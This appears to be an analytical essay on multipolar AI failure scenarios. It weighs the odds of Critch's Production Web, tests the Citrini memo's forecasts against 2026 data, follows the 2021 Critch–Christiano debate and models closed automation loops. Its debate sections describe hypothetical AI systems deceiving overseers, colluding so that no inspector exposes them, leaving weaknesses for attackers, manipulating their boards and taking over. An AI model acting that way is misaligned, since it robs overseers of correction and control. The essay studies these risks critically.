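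Sahoo's partial answer is an index that doesn't depend on approval. It is a weighted average of four quantities: the share of widely seen works made mainly by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much of social and creative life takes place between people, and how diverse AI-generated culture is compared with human culture. Suppose the four have equal weight and values of 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, so the index is 0.6. If contact between people then falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while diversity rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the index is still 0.6, although people now spend much more of their lives talking to machines. Sahoo's proposed rule would catch this, because a large enough fall in any one of the four within twelve months triggers a review.

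The index measures who makes and chooses culture, not whether the culture does people any good, and people have written plenty of propaganda without AI. The timing of Sahoo's proposal is more promising, because citizens' assemblies would set standards for a class of AI products before companies release them. If people write down now what they would count as a loss, they can later check their views against that record, even if they have good reasons to revise it.

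### The arithmetic of long stories

If each of the seven links has an 80% chance of holding, given that all the earlier ones have held, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 90% per link it is about 48%, and at 52% it is about 1%. People who disagree moderately about each link can therefore disagree widely about the whole story.

The probability of each link depends on the links before it. If inspectors can no longer find problems, people are much less likely to agree on a shutdown, so failure to stop is more probable than it would be in an otherwise normal world. Someone who estimates each link separately and then multiplies the estimates will get a probability for the whole story that is too low.

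Splitting the story more finely can produce the same mistake. If a forecaster splits each link in two and gives all fourteen halves 90%, the total drops from 48% to 23%, although nothing about the world has changed. A consistent forecaster would have given each half about 95%. Critics of such calculations call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and it is a good reason to distrust a very low probability reached by listing many steps.

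The multiplication is more useful for finding the weakest link. If six links are each 95% likely and one is 10% likely, the story's probability is about 7%, and more evidence for the six strong links could raise it only to 10%. In the Production Web, a doubter should look hardest at closure and at how cheap goods lead to depletion, the links that Critch supports least.

The same arithmetic applies to his agent-agnostic argument that it hardly matters who carries out a step. Suppose delegation could come about through management software (version 1a), coding tools (1b) or DAOs (1d). If each route has a 50% chance of working and the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Stopping any one route leaves the other two, and the whole story is 1.75 times as probable as it would be with only one route.

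But the routes may not be independent. A single law requiring a person to approve every large contract could block all three. Suppose there is a 40% chance that governments pass and enforce such a law. Each route must then work five times out of six without the law to keep its overall 50% chance. The chance that at least one works is 0.6 × (1 − (1/6)³), or just under 60%, and adding more routes can never raise it above 60%. Retelling a story with new actors makes it more probable only if the new actors could overcome what stopped the old ones.

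### The odds people have given

Carlsmith did a calculation of this kind for the takeover story in 2021. He multiplied six conditional probabilities, ranging from 40% to 95%, and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

In the same year, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction at 10% or more, and the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3%. If the seven links are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 72% to give 10% overall. That is a lot of confidence to place in steps such as closure, which nobody has yet observed. Comparing his two estimates is perhaps more informative than considering either alone, because he thought the multipolar danger was at least three times as likely when most writing on the subject was about unipolar takeover.

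Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in 2021. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. The respondents disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't show how likely one is. Someone who gave a scenario 20% might think the overall danger was 50% or 1%, which would make that scenario's probability 10% or 0.2%. The answers also predate ChatGPT and everything firms have done with AI agents since, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

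Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability of extinction. They describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, but concede that neither has an agreed unit of measurement. Their restraint seems sensible, because a stated probability adds no evidence about the links themselves, though readers can use it to judge how worried its author is and sometimes to spot an inconsistency in the author's beliefs.

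### Stories with dates

Critch counts the days in his fastest version but never says when day one is, and Christiano gives a range of decades for his transition. An unimportant error of timing can't refute stories dated this loosely, but neither can a particular year passing without the events they describe.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the development of AI month by month, with numbers, and in one of its two endings the machines take over. The team graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and updated the grading in July. In February, it estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, twelve months of the story take about eighteen months of real time, so a reader can postpone the later dates without rejecting the story.

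People who grade their own forecasts also choose what to count, so it would be better if someone else graded them too. The forecasts whose dates have passed mostly concern what AI systems can do and how the companies that build them are faring, so even a perfect score on those would not test the prediction of a takeover.

### The Citrini memo

The best-known story about automated firms that gives specific dates is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a financial memo by Citrini Research, a small Wall Street research firm. It was published on 22 February 2026 but is dated 30 June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". By the fictional date, US unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high, and workers' share of gross domestic product (GDP) has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

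The trouble starts with decisions that make sense for each company. A firm that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. It saves $15 million, its AI suppliers gain $15 million, and its workers lose $30 million. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber. People like her cut their spending, companies that sell to them lose revenue, and those companies protect their profits by replacing more staff with AI. Later the losses reach loans made to software companies and the $13 trillion mortgage market, because lenders had assumed that professionals would keep their salaries.

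The memo covers adoption and delegation at length. It also hints at closure when it describes shopping agents that trade with one another and pay in digital currency to avoid card fees of 2–3%. But most of the companies in the memo suffer because people can no longer afford their products, which would not hurt companies in a closed loop. So even if every figure came true, the memo would show that automation can impoverish customers, but not whether firms can manage without them.

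Investors took Citrini's memo seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the memo may have contributed to a fall in share prices that week, though nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of other news. Economists were less impressed. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which accused Citrini of ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals.

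One such fundamental is that money a company stops paying its workers goes to somebody else. In Citrini's example, the $30 million that workers lose becomes income for AI suppliers and either profit for the owners or lower prices for customers. Total demand falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the workers did and neither investment nor government spending makes up the difference. Output that somebody has paid for is somebody's income, which contradicts the idea behind "Ghost GDP", Citrini's phrase for output that never circulates through the real economy. The more defensible version of the claim is that the income goes to people who save more of it. That could still cause a recession, but the memo does not estimate the quantities that determine how deep it would be.

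### How its early markers stand

Several of Citrini's figures are for October 2026 or soon after, so readers can already compare them with events. In the memo, the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 by October. The index closed at a record 7,822.72 on 6 October, about 2% short of that, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). Citrini also has "the Nasdaq" above 30,000 without saying which Nasdaq index it means, and the forecast's accuracy depends on the index. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies, was around 31,300 in early October, while the broader Nasdaq Composite closed at 26,478 on 27 October, as The Business Times reported in *US stocks* (2026).

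Citrini's jobs forecast was badly wrong. It had job openings falling below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, the most since May 2024, the Los Angeles Times reported in *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026). That was 569,000 more than a year earlier, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Citrini may have meant the figures published in October, which would cover August, but even the year's low point, in March, was 6.9 million. The memo also has about 1.7 unemployed people for every opening. The real ratio was about 0.9, based on the 1.09 openings per unemployed person in The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026).

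Bond yields have also moved in the opposite direction from the memo's story. In the memo, the yield on ten-year US government bonds starts falling in October from 4.3% and reaches 3.2% within four months, as investors begin to expect weaker spending. On 4 December it stood at 5.04%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The same article credits the AI investment boom with adding factory and construction jobs, which suggests that at least some of the money companies spend on AI is currently going to other people as wages.

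The unemployment rate of 4.0% in November is weaker evidence than it looks. In Citrini's memo, unemployment has not soared by this point, and the actual rate fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce, in a month when employers cut 6,000 jobs. Hiring has been sluggish, and young people in particular are struggling to find work. The layoff rate in the information sector, which includes software publishers, reached 2.7% in October, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic, as NDTV Profit reported in *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). That fits the memo, but in the memo job openings also collapse in finance, whereas finance and insurance companies added 162,000 openings in October.

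The memo's strangest match with real events concerns ServiceNow, which sells software that companies use to run their internal operations. In the memo, its shares fall 18% in October 2026 because its clients have cut 15% of their staff and cancelled 15% of their software licences. On 28 October the real shares fell 18% in after-hours trading because the company's earnings had disappointed investors, largely due to its purchase of the security firm Armis, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026). Lost licences had not shown up in the company's sales. Subscription revenue had grown by 21%, and ServiceNow (2026) raised its forecast for the year. Citrini still deserves some credit, because investors were worried that AI would upset the business of selling software by subscription, according to UA.News' *ServiceNow shares fall 24% after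 quarterly report* (2026), which draws on CNBC's coverage of the next day, when the fall reached 24%.

Some of these markers test the memo better than others. The S&P 500 came close to Citrini's figure, but that is weak support because an optimist about AI would also have predicted record share prices in 2026. Job openings and bond yields are better tests because the memo, unlike the optimist, predicted that both would fall. Neither has, so the memo's timetable looks wrong. The mechanism could still start later, and the memo's most dramatic predictions, including a recession by the middle of 2027, are not yet due.

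Kalshi, which runs markets for betting on future events, offers a contract based on the memo. It pays out if at least three of five things happen before July 2028: unemployment above 10%, a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500 from its level when the contract began, house prices down more than 10% in a year in any of six large cities, workers' share of national income below 50%, or consumer prices lower than a year before. Traders first put the odds at around 10% and soon raised them to over 30%. The copy of the contract on Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* showed odds of 31% in mid-June.

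None of the five conditions mentions AI. A contract written at the start of 2008 with the same terms would have paid out during the financial crisis, when share prices halved, house prices collapsed in Phoenix and consumer prices fell. The 31% is therefore the price of a bet on a severe slump from any cause. A contract that also required companies' spending on AI to rise while they cut white-collar jobs would come closer to testing what Citrini described.

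## The argument over whether obedient AI systems could produce this outcome

The dated figures in Citrini's memo can be used to test how fast firms automate and what happens to their workers, but not drift, which has so far been tested mostly by argument. The most detailed argument took place in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on 31 March 2021. The commenters disagreed about whether the companies in his story could ruin everyone while each company's software did what its owners wanted. If they could, making AI systems obedient would leave much of the danger in place. If not, the Production Web is a story about badly built software, and alignment researchers are already working on the right problem.

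### Where the shareholders' money goes

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, saw nothing especially multipolar about the failures in the stories. The management assistants and the DAOs seemed to her misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not pursue their own users' goals. She granted that a world of many AI systems has some problems of its own. Systems serving different users might settle into an outcome that is worse for all the users than some alternative, as on Alexander's lake. Well-behaved systems might also have to compete with badly behaved ones already in use. But she did not see either problem highlighted in the plot.

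Critch asked for one decision in the stories that showed a system badly misaligned with its user. Christiano replied that the stories describe too few decisions for anyone to tell. He then asked Critch to identify the decision at which a firm starts using its resources in ways its shareholders would object to. He argued that even a firm aligned with its shareholders would automate completely, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. None of this hurts the shareholders, who can still receive the proceeds. The companies in version 1a roughly maximise production, but shareholders want production only for what it can buy them. If a company values production for its own sake, it must have acquired that goal somewhere, and Critch doesn't describe where.

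Christiano asked the same question about the ending, in which companies still build factories and supply electricity while drinking water runs out. He asked why a company that served its owners would not put the same effort into finding them water, and why its automated chief executive would not explain to the board much earlier where the industry was heading. He saw two possible answers. The chief executives might have handed over to successors that were not aligned, in which case Kosoy was right. Or firms that helped people might have been outcompeted by firms that didn't. In that case he wanted to know what the helpful firm had given up, since it could accumulate resources just as its rivals did and let its shareholders decide how to use them.

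One commenter thought Christiano was giving today's companies too much credit. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, exploiting customers who also own its shares, or destroying a rival in which its shareholders have invested. These examples show that serving shareholders is a much higher standard than maximising the share price. But they don't support Critch's claim about alignment, because software that poisons a shareholder to make her shares more valuable is not doing what she wants.

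Alexander's example of fish farmers who share a lake is a better defence of Critch's view. Perfectly obedient software would switch off its farmer's filter, because doing so makes him more money whatever his neighbours do. If a thousand farmers used such software, they would all be ruined, although no program ever acted against its own farmer's interests. Critch said that he had meant his stories to be read as failures of bargaining, and that he should have used the phrase more often.

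This defence could explain why the oxygen runs out, since each company uses a little of an atmosphere that everybody shares, but not why a company stops paying dividends it can afford. The farmers could also learn from their software that a rule requiring filters would leave them all better off. Much of the later argument was about whether anyone would give such a warning and whether anyone could act on it.

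### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch's main reply was that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks, whereas Critch thinks of it as a quantity that researchers will find ways to increase but will not make perfect. He considers it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as exactly 1. For example, 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the same power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

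Critch's calculation works as the warning about rounding he intended, but it is much less convincing as a model of a company. Suppose a company makes a million automated decisions, and each has a 99.99% chance of being what its owners want. On average, 100 decisions will be wrong. The minuscule number Critch calculates is the chance that all million will be right, a standard no human company has ever met. It would be the company's chance of survival only if a single mistake were fatal, the mistakes were independent of one another, and nobody ever corrected them.

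Mistakes by AI systems may well not be independent. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance that the company's software has a flaw that makes all one million of its decisions wrong, and that it otherwise makes no mistakes. The average number of mistakes is still 100, but trouble is now much less likely and far worse when it comes. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how correlated mistakes could fool human overseers. If many agents share the same weakness, one unusual input can lead them all to the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and their agreement looks like proof that several agents have checked the work.

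Correcting mistakes makes even more difference. If people or other programs have a 99% chance of reversing each of 100 independent mistakes before it does damage, one remains on average, and the chance that none remains rises from practically zero to about 37%. If they have a 99.99% chance of reversing each one, the chance that none remains rises to about 99%.

Drift is usually more gradual than this, so it may be better to picture a gap between what the company does and what its owners want. Suppose each round of decisions widens the gap by *e*, always in the same direction, and the owners then close a fraction *c* of the whole gap. The gap stops growing at about *e*/*c*, when each round's correction cancels that round's error. If the owners close 1% of the gap each round, the limit is about 100 times one round's error. If they close only 0.01%, the limit is a hundred times higher, and if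 they stop correcting, there is no limit. Alexander did not know whether errors accumulating through a hundred layers of companies would have a limit. On this model they would, provided that each layer kept correcting a fixed share of the gap.

Critch considered whether a system that was close enough to what people wanted might help them correct it further. He doubted that many systems would be close enough, or that anyone could define "close enough" without considering how other parties were bargaining. The case for compounding therefore depends on whether owners keep correcting their systems, and Critch argued that they would stop.

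### Why boards might stop checking

In Critch's account, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep the company closer to what the board wants. Then the board realises that these meetings are making the company slow and uncompetitive, and tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Critch imagines the board replying, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch points to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

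Critch's best argument in the exchange is probably the case in which the AI chief executive is honest and does as it is told, and the board knows that the company is giving something up. The engineers who switched off the emergency brake on Uber's car made a similar choice under similar pressure.

Christiano was unconvinced. He regards a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while moving further from what the owner wants as a central example of misalignment. He thought exactly this would happen if people put existing machine learning systems in charge of companies without making any progress on alignment. He also considers a system clearly misaligned if it takes your belongings and keeps them unless you check on it every day, or if it behaves well only while you can check and knows that its other actions will kill you.

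Fewer check-ins with an aligned chief executive should lead only to small mistakes, but in Critch's story the owners lose what matters most to them. An aligned executive should act like a good house-sitter who has been told not to call about small problems while the owner is abroad for a year. She will probably hire the wrong plumber and kill a plant or two, but she will not sell the house, even though nobody is checking, because she knows that the owner wants to come home to it.

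One commenter suggested that the disagreement was about how much effort a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system was probably only slightly misaligned to begin with, as Critch says. If a check-in takes a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to get harder as systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive anyway.

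If that guess is right, it is a problem for Critch's argument, because two days every quarter is about 2% of the year, and the software could keep working on most things while the board met. Rivals would have to be very evenly matched for the lost time to decide which of them survived. Boards would have a much stronger reason to drop a check that took months, but a system that needed that long a check would be badly misaligned. Critch's argument works better for approving individual decisions, where an hour's delay might lose a deal. Evidence about how firms use human review can help settle how often they give it up.

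Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives don't arrange a truce themselves. Each could explain the danger to its board, propose a scheme for slowing down, and find that many of the other chief executives had had the same idea. Kosoy similarly argued that uncooperative AI systems would have an incentive to become cooperative if they thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same. People who knew how to make a system serve one owner could then leave much of the work on cooperation to the systems.

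Critch replied that a system can serve its own board very well and still be bad at bargaining with other companies. Christiano agreed that alignment doesn't guarantee success at bargaining, but the companies in the Production Web are supposed to be exceptionally creative negotiators. Critch's argument requires them to be good at making deals about steel but bad at making deals about safety. His explanation is that they can agree on simple objectives, such as production, but not on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. This is partly plausible, since it is easier to weigh a tonne of steel than to tell whether a rival's board really reviews its decisions. But the companies could still agree on a crude rule, such as a 24-hour wait before any very large deal, which an outsider could check from the time stamps.

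One commenter proposed a case in which two nearly aligned systems compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable. Each gives 90% of its weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and each has learned to play its best response to the other. The numbers are hard to arrange with only two systems, because each must gain more than nine units of resources for every unit of human welfare it destroys. It is much easier with a thousand systems. Suppose human welfare starts at 100, and each system can seize some resources by destroying 0.1 units of it. Each system counts that loss as 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so it will go ahead if it gains more than 0.9 units of resources. If all thousand do this, human welfare falls to zero.

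So systems that care a great deal about people can still ruin them if there are enough systems and they cannot make binding agreements. The commenter doubted that real systems would behave like this, because a system that acted only in ways people would approve of would not play that strategy, and a system this bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

### Would honest advisers raise the alarm?

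Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on the long-term effects of AI, thought the stories neglected governments. He pointed out that a few countries dominate the world economy. In his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. He seems to have adjusted the world total for local prices but not China's output, so their real share was probably higher. The AI and computing industries are even more concentrated.

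Shulman's argument requires only modest alignment, in which a government's own AI will not blatantly lie about humanity's approaching extermination. If such advisers were also superintelligent, they would tell leaders that unregulated AI was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders. Governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons. Inside a country, the advisers could also help stop an AI company or its products from overthrowing the government. Internationally, the leading powers are few enough to bargain, and rich enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone can block them.

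He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he argued that it is very hard to get from competing corporate boards to extinction unless one-to-one alignment fails badly, for governments as well as companies. He thought reasonably effective alignment would remove a large majority of the risk. Critch asked him for a percentage and gave his own estimates, quoted earlier, for a race to the bottom and a unipolar takeover. Critch added that both estimates had fallen over the previous three years or so because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

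Another commenter replied with a version of Critch's war story in which nobody lies. Leaders leave military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are extremely competent at making them. The systems commit their countries to instant retaliation and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is safe. Then something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand so much power to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at predicting the risk of doing so.

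The commenter was less sure. Leaders who had seen their systems outperform people in many other fields might assume the systems were better at this too, and competition might discourage them from checking. Even leaders who could take back control might be afraid to do so during a war. The commenter also suggested that leaders might not be able to judge these systems properly until research on cooperation between AI systems had succeeded, which is the kind of research Critch wanted more of.

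Shulman is right that honest advice makes the final stages of the Production Web much harder to believe. I would not expect governments to ignore a trusted adviser who told them that the air was running out. The middle of the story is harder to judge, because an AI adviser would first have to earn that trust. A system might correctly forecast ten thousand quarterly sales figures without giving anyone much reason to trust its forecast of an event that has never happened. And if it forecast a 5% chance of catastrophe in thirty years and a near certainty of enormous profits until then, leaders might believe it and still wait. Shulman expected them to treat the danger like nuclear war, where they would be among the first to die, and not like climate change, but that seems more likely when the danger is close.

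### Do the producers cooperate better than their owners?

Critch then tried to explain how companies and countries that care about people could lose to ones that don't. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture begins to put efficiency ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive, for example by building fully automated companies, and A begins to threaten B. A's leaders no longer have the power to suppress the subculture, so B allows a similar one to grow. In this version, the AI systems serve the subculture faithfully, and the people in the subculture don't mind if humanity disappears.

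Christiano asked what advantage the subculture has. People who care about human welfare can also invest most of their money, and he had calculated that a slightly lower savings rate would reduce their share of the world only very slowly. The subculture might use AI that others consider too unreliable, but then the problem would again be one-to-one alignment.

Christiano also mentioned a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups whose members share the same values might beat groups whose members don't, because they waste less effort on bargaining. For example, if the people who produce research and the people who use it want different things, the producers may withhold results to get a better price. Critch said this was close to what he had in mind. In his scenario, the parts of each culture in charge of production cooperate so well with their counterparts elsewhere that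 they eventually overwhelm the cultures they came from.

Christiano objected that the companies in the Production Web do not share values in this sense, because they compete for profit and influence. Suppose the United States and China both have widget industries. An American firm that gave its best ideas to Chinese rivals would lose money, and competitors would drive it out of business. A firm that sold the ideas for as much as it could get would prosper, but it would also be doing what its American owners wanted. He asked Critch for a concrete example of production-minded parts of two rival cultures working together in a way that overwhelmed both cultures.

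Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if this benefited both. This is possible. Suppose one monopoly sells a part to another, which uses it to make a finished product. The first firm has no costs, the second pays only for the part, and customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of *P* dollars. If each firm sets its price to maximise its own profit, the part costs $50, the product costs $75, customers buy 25 units, and the firms earn $1,875 between them. If they cooperate and set the final price at $50, customers buy 50 units and the firms earn $2,500. Fast, inventive negotiators should find deals like this.

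But the owners of both firms earn more from the deal, and their customers pay less. The example explains how automated companies might grow quickly, but not why their owners would lose control. Critch added that the parts of a company that become good at bargaining are selected for speed and simplicity, so they may be less aligned with human survival than the company they take over. Christiano wanted him to illustrate this claim, but this part of the discussion ended without an example. Critch said he planned to gather the main confusions into a new post.

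### Why no inspector blows the whistle

Christiano posted his own failure story a week after Critch's, and readers questioned it just as closely. When Critch asked which machines in it were misaligned, and why, Christiano replied that all of them were, because each looks for plans whose results people will judge to be good in hindsight and none cares whether people actually get what they want. The machines running the factory that invents its earnings know that its customers will be unhappy when they find out. The systems that build the sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses for attackers who will help keep up appearances. The watchdogs in the story frighten or comfort people depending on what people have asked for, whereas aligned watchdogs would explain the risks as well as they could.

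He said explicitly that this is not a story in which helpful machines produce a bad result by interacting. So it is a poor example of obedient systems causing a multipolar failure, even though it has many companies and governments and plenty of competition.

If each AI system pursues only its own interests, one of them should have a reason to expose the others. A commenter asked why a security system couldn't earn an enormous reward by reporting the plot to seize the cameras. The plot needs a very large number of systems to keep quiet, and a single convincing report would ruin it.

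Christiano expected conflicts between the machines, though he supposed that most would be about as ordinary as the competition between McDonald's and Burger King's marketing systems. But many of the systems could do well in a world where people were deluded, so they would tend to bring one about, possibly without any explicit agreement. He also agreed that whistleblowing would work if people could understand the evidence. People would train systems specifically to explain such risks, so they wouldn't need to rely on conflict between machines. In the story, however, people can't understand the evidence. The plan might depend on tiny machines with complicated behaviour, or on new AI systems designed by other AI systems, and it would not look clearly bad to people even after someone had pointed out every catch.

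This reply makes the story consistent but less likely. An inspector can sometimes expose a plot without explaining all of it, for example by predicting that a particular camera will show a full warehouse at noon on Thursday and that someone who walks in will find it empty. People can check that without understanding how the trick works. Christiano's ending requires that no such simple test exists, or that the inspectors all have the same reason to keep quiet. Inspectors built from the same model might also miss the same problem, as Gradient Institute warns, so five automated inspectors could catch little more than one would. Christiano himself called this one of the big ways in which his story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations. He thought there would probably be enough time for AI systems to help solve alignment or reorganise the world before events became so hard to understand.

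Wei Dai wondered why people in the story had not lost their minds, given that countries, parties and individuals could all aim AI-written propaganda at one another. Christiano answered that the AI systems were still aligned enough to protect people from it, and that automated systems would examine most messages before anybody read them. Dai asked how a filter could distinguish an honest argument about morality from an attempt to convert someone by slow manipulation. He worried that if it flagged any surprising change of mind, people would learn to say only what would not be flagged, and human moral progress would come to depend on the filters. Christiano said he had a different kind of filter in mind. Dai's worry bears on obedience because a filter could do exactly what its user asked and still help determine what the user came to believe.

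### What they agreed on, and what stayed open

Rohin Shah, summarising both stories for his newsletter, thought that each depended on people failing to coordinate and on AI systems failing to do what people intend. He thought that fixing either failure would make the stories implausible. Critch agreed, adding that better alignment methods and better methods of cooperation would complement each other, and that the real problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment. Christiano thought this meant they broadly agreed.

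They still disagreed about where new researchers would do the most good. Critch expected technology companies to pay for alignment work anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. He therefore preferred that newcomers work on neglected problems of bargaining and governance. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, and that a field is hard to expand quickly. He also expected many customers to be satisfied with misaligned systems that passed every audit people could understand.

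Christiano also noticed a tension in Critch's position. Critch had previously argued that reliability is by far the most important factor in companies' decisions to adopt a new technology, yet the companies in his story accept less reliable software because it is faster. Critch explained that he meant a threshold, where companies wait until a system is reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage, which may be well short of what would keep humanity safe. This is close to Christiano's point about satisfied customers, since both expect the market to accept systems that are not aligned enough. They left the question of timing open, partly because companies keep much of the relevant information confidential.

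The commenter who had asked about the cost of check-ins saw one practical difference between the stories. In Critch's view, people could stay safe through constant vigilance, using good institutions, close monitoring and less competition to keep slightly misaligned systems under control. In Christiano's story, people try something like this and it works for a while before it fails.

Later versions of the story resolved some of the questions from 2021. In Critch and Russell's revision, the companies' goals come from imitating human executives. But software that pursues its own market share when its owners want something else is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so this explanation supports Kosoy's position.

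Grey and Segerie's 2025 retelling gives Critch's argument more support. Their steel company's switch to automated suppliers is the most concrete example so far of automated firms favouring one another. It explains why such firms would trade together, though not why they would stop paying their owners. Their version of the check-in argument is also stronger than the original, because the shareholders themselves object to requiring human approval. The software can therefore obey its owners perfectly while they lose track of what it does.

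Christiano's question still applies to the companies in Kulveit and colleagues' broader account, also from 2025. Why would an AI that wants to help its owner let the owner become powerless? The question is harder to apply to a state, where an official's AI might serve the official faithfully at the citizens' expense.

Two papers from 2026 affect how to judge the answer. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment only if it is permanent, so by their standard a board that has cancelled its check-ins is safe as long as it can restore them. Sahoo is concerned that AI may change what people want. An AI chief executive that had spent ten years gradually persuading its board to want more factories would pass Christiano's test, which is whether a system acts against its owner's wishes.

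## Economic models of self-sustaining automation

Most of the 2021 argument was about why an automated company would stop serving its owners. Economists can start with the simpler question of whether a group of companies could keep growing if nobody outside the group bought anything from them. The Production Web story depends on this being possible, but Critch only asserts that it is.

### Can two companies live off each other?

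Alexander describes a very small closed loop in *Ascended Economy?*. A robot company needs only steel, which it buys from a steel company that needs only mining robots. Both will sell for money, but neither needs an outside customer. He gives no figures, so suppose that each robot mines enough ore for 10 tonnes of steel a year, that building a robot takes 40 tonnes, and that 10% of robots wear out each year. In a year, a fleet of 1,000 robots then mines enough ore for 10,000 tonnes of steel, which builds 250 new robots, while 100 old ones wear out. The fleet grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years.

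If people take 5% of the steel, the fleet's growth falls to 13.75% a year. They could take as much as 60% before the fleet stopped growing. So a loop that can run without people may also be able to support them generously, and showing that such a loop is possible doesn't show that it would leave people without support. But if each robot mined only 3 tonnes a year, the fleet would shrink by 2.5% a year even if people took nothing.

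Real robots, however, need more than steel. Suppose each one also needs a computer chip that costs as much as 10 tonnes of steel. Growth falls to 10%, which is still workable, but the loop now depends on a chip maker that wants steel or money. To close the loop, the chip maker and all its suppliers would have to join it. Alexander says a single self-sustaining loop would suffice, but that he doesn't understand the real economy well enough to know whether a complete one could form.

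He also doubts that anyone would create one on purpose, because companies arise to satisfy human demand and nobody has a demand for endless steel and robots. A rich person could pay for such a loop but would have little reason to. He thinks people should also remain the last owners. If one fund owns a company and a second fund owns the first, somebody still put in the original money. (He follows this with "is this right?")

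Alexander allows two exceptions. One is an accident, such as when two pricing programs responded to each other and drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. The other is his earlier worry about small errors adding up through many layers. He mentions people who consider spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London to trade a fraction of a second faster, and he isn't sure whose needs that serves.

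The book shows that two programs can fall into a loop that nobody wanted. But that loop only changed a number on a web page, whereas the steel companies would have to mine ore for years without any owner demanding dividends. The argument about ownership also has a gap. Someone who owned the robot fleet and took no steel for fifty years would have about a thousand times as many robots. That could be good investing or a loss of control, depending on whether she could still get the steel if she asked for it.

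### What it costs to spend on people

Christiano replied to Critch that caring about people puts a competitor at very little disadvantage. He based this on a numerical example comparing a person who saves 95% of her income with an economy that saves 99% on average. He said her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

We can check this. Suppose everyone earns the same return *r* and reinvests a fixed fraction of it. After *t* years, the economy has grown by a factor *G* = e^(0.99*rt*), and her wealth has grown by e^(0.95*rt*), which equals *G*^(0.95/0.99). Dividing her growth by the economy's gives the change in her share:

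new share ÷ old share = *G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

For *G* = 10,000 this is 0.69, so her share falls by about 31%, though she is nearly 6,900 times richer than when she started. On these assumptions the economy would have to grow 28 million-fold to halve her share. The true loss is smaller than Christiano claimed, so correcting his error strengthens his argument.

The robot example shows how his figure could be closer to the truth. Owners have to replace worn-out machines before they can expand, so whatever they consume comes out of a smaller surplus. If one owner takes 1% of the steel and another takes 5%, their fleets grow by 14.75% and 13.75% a year. If the fleets start at the same size, after about 67 years the first is 10,000 times its original size and the second is 56% as large as the first.

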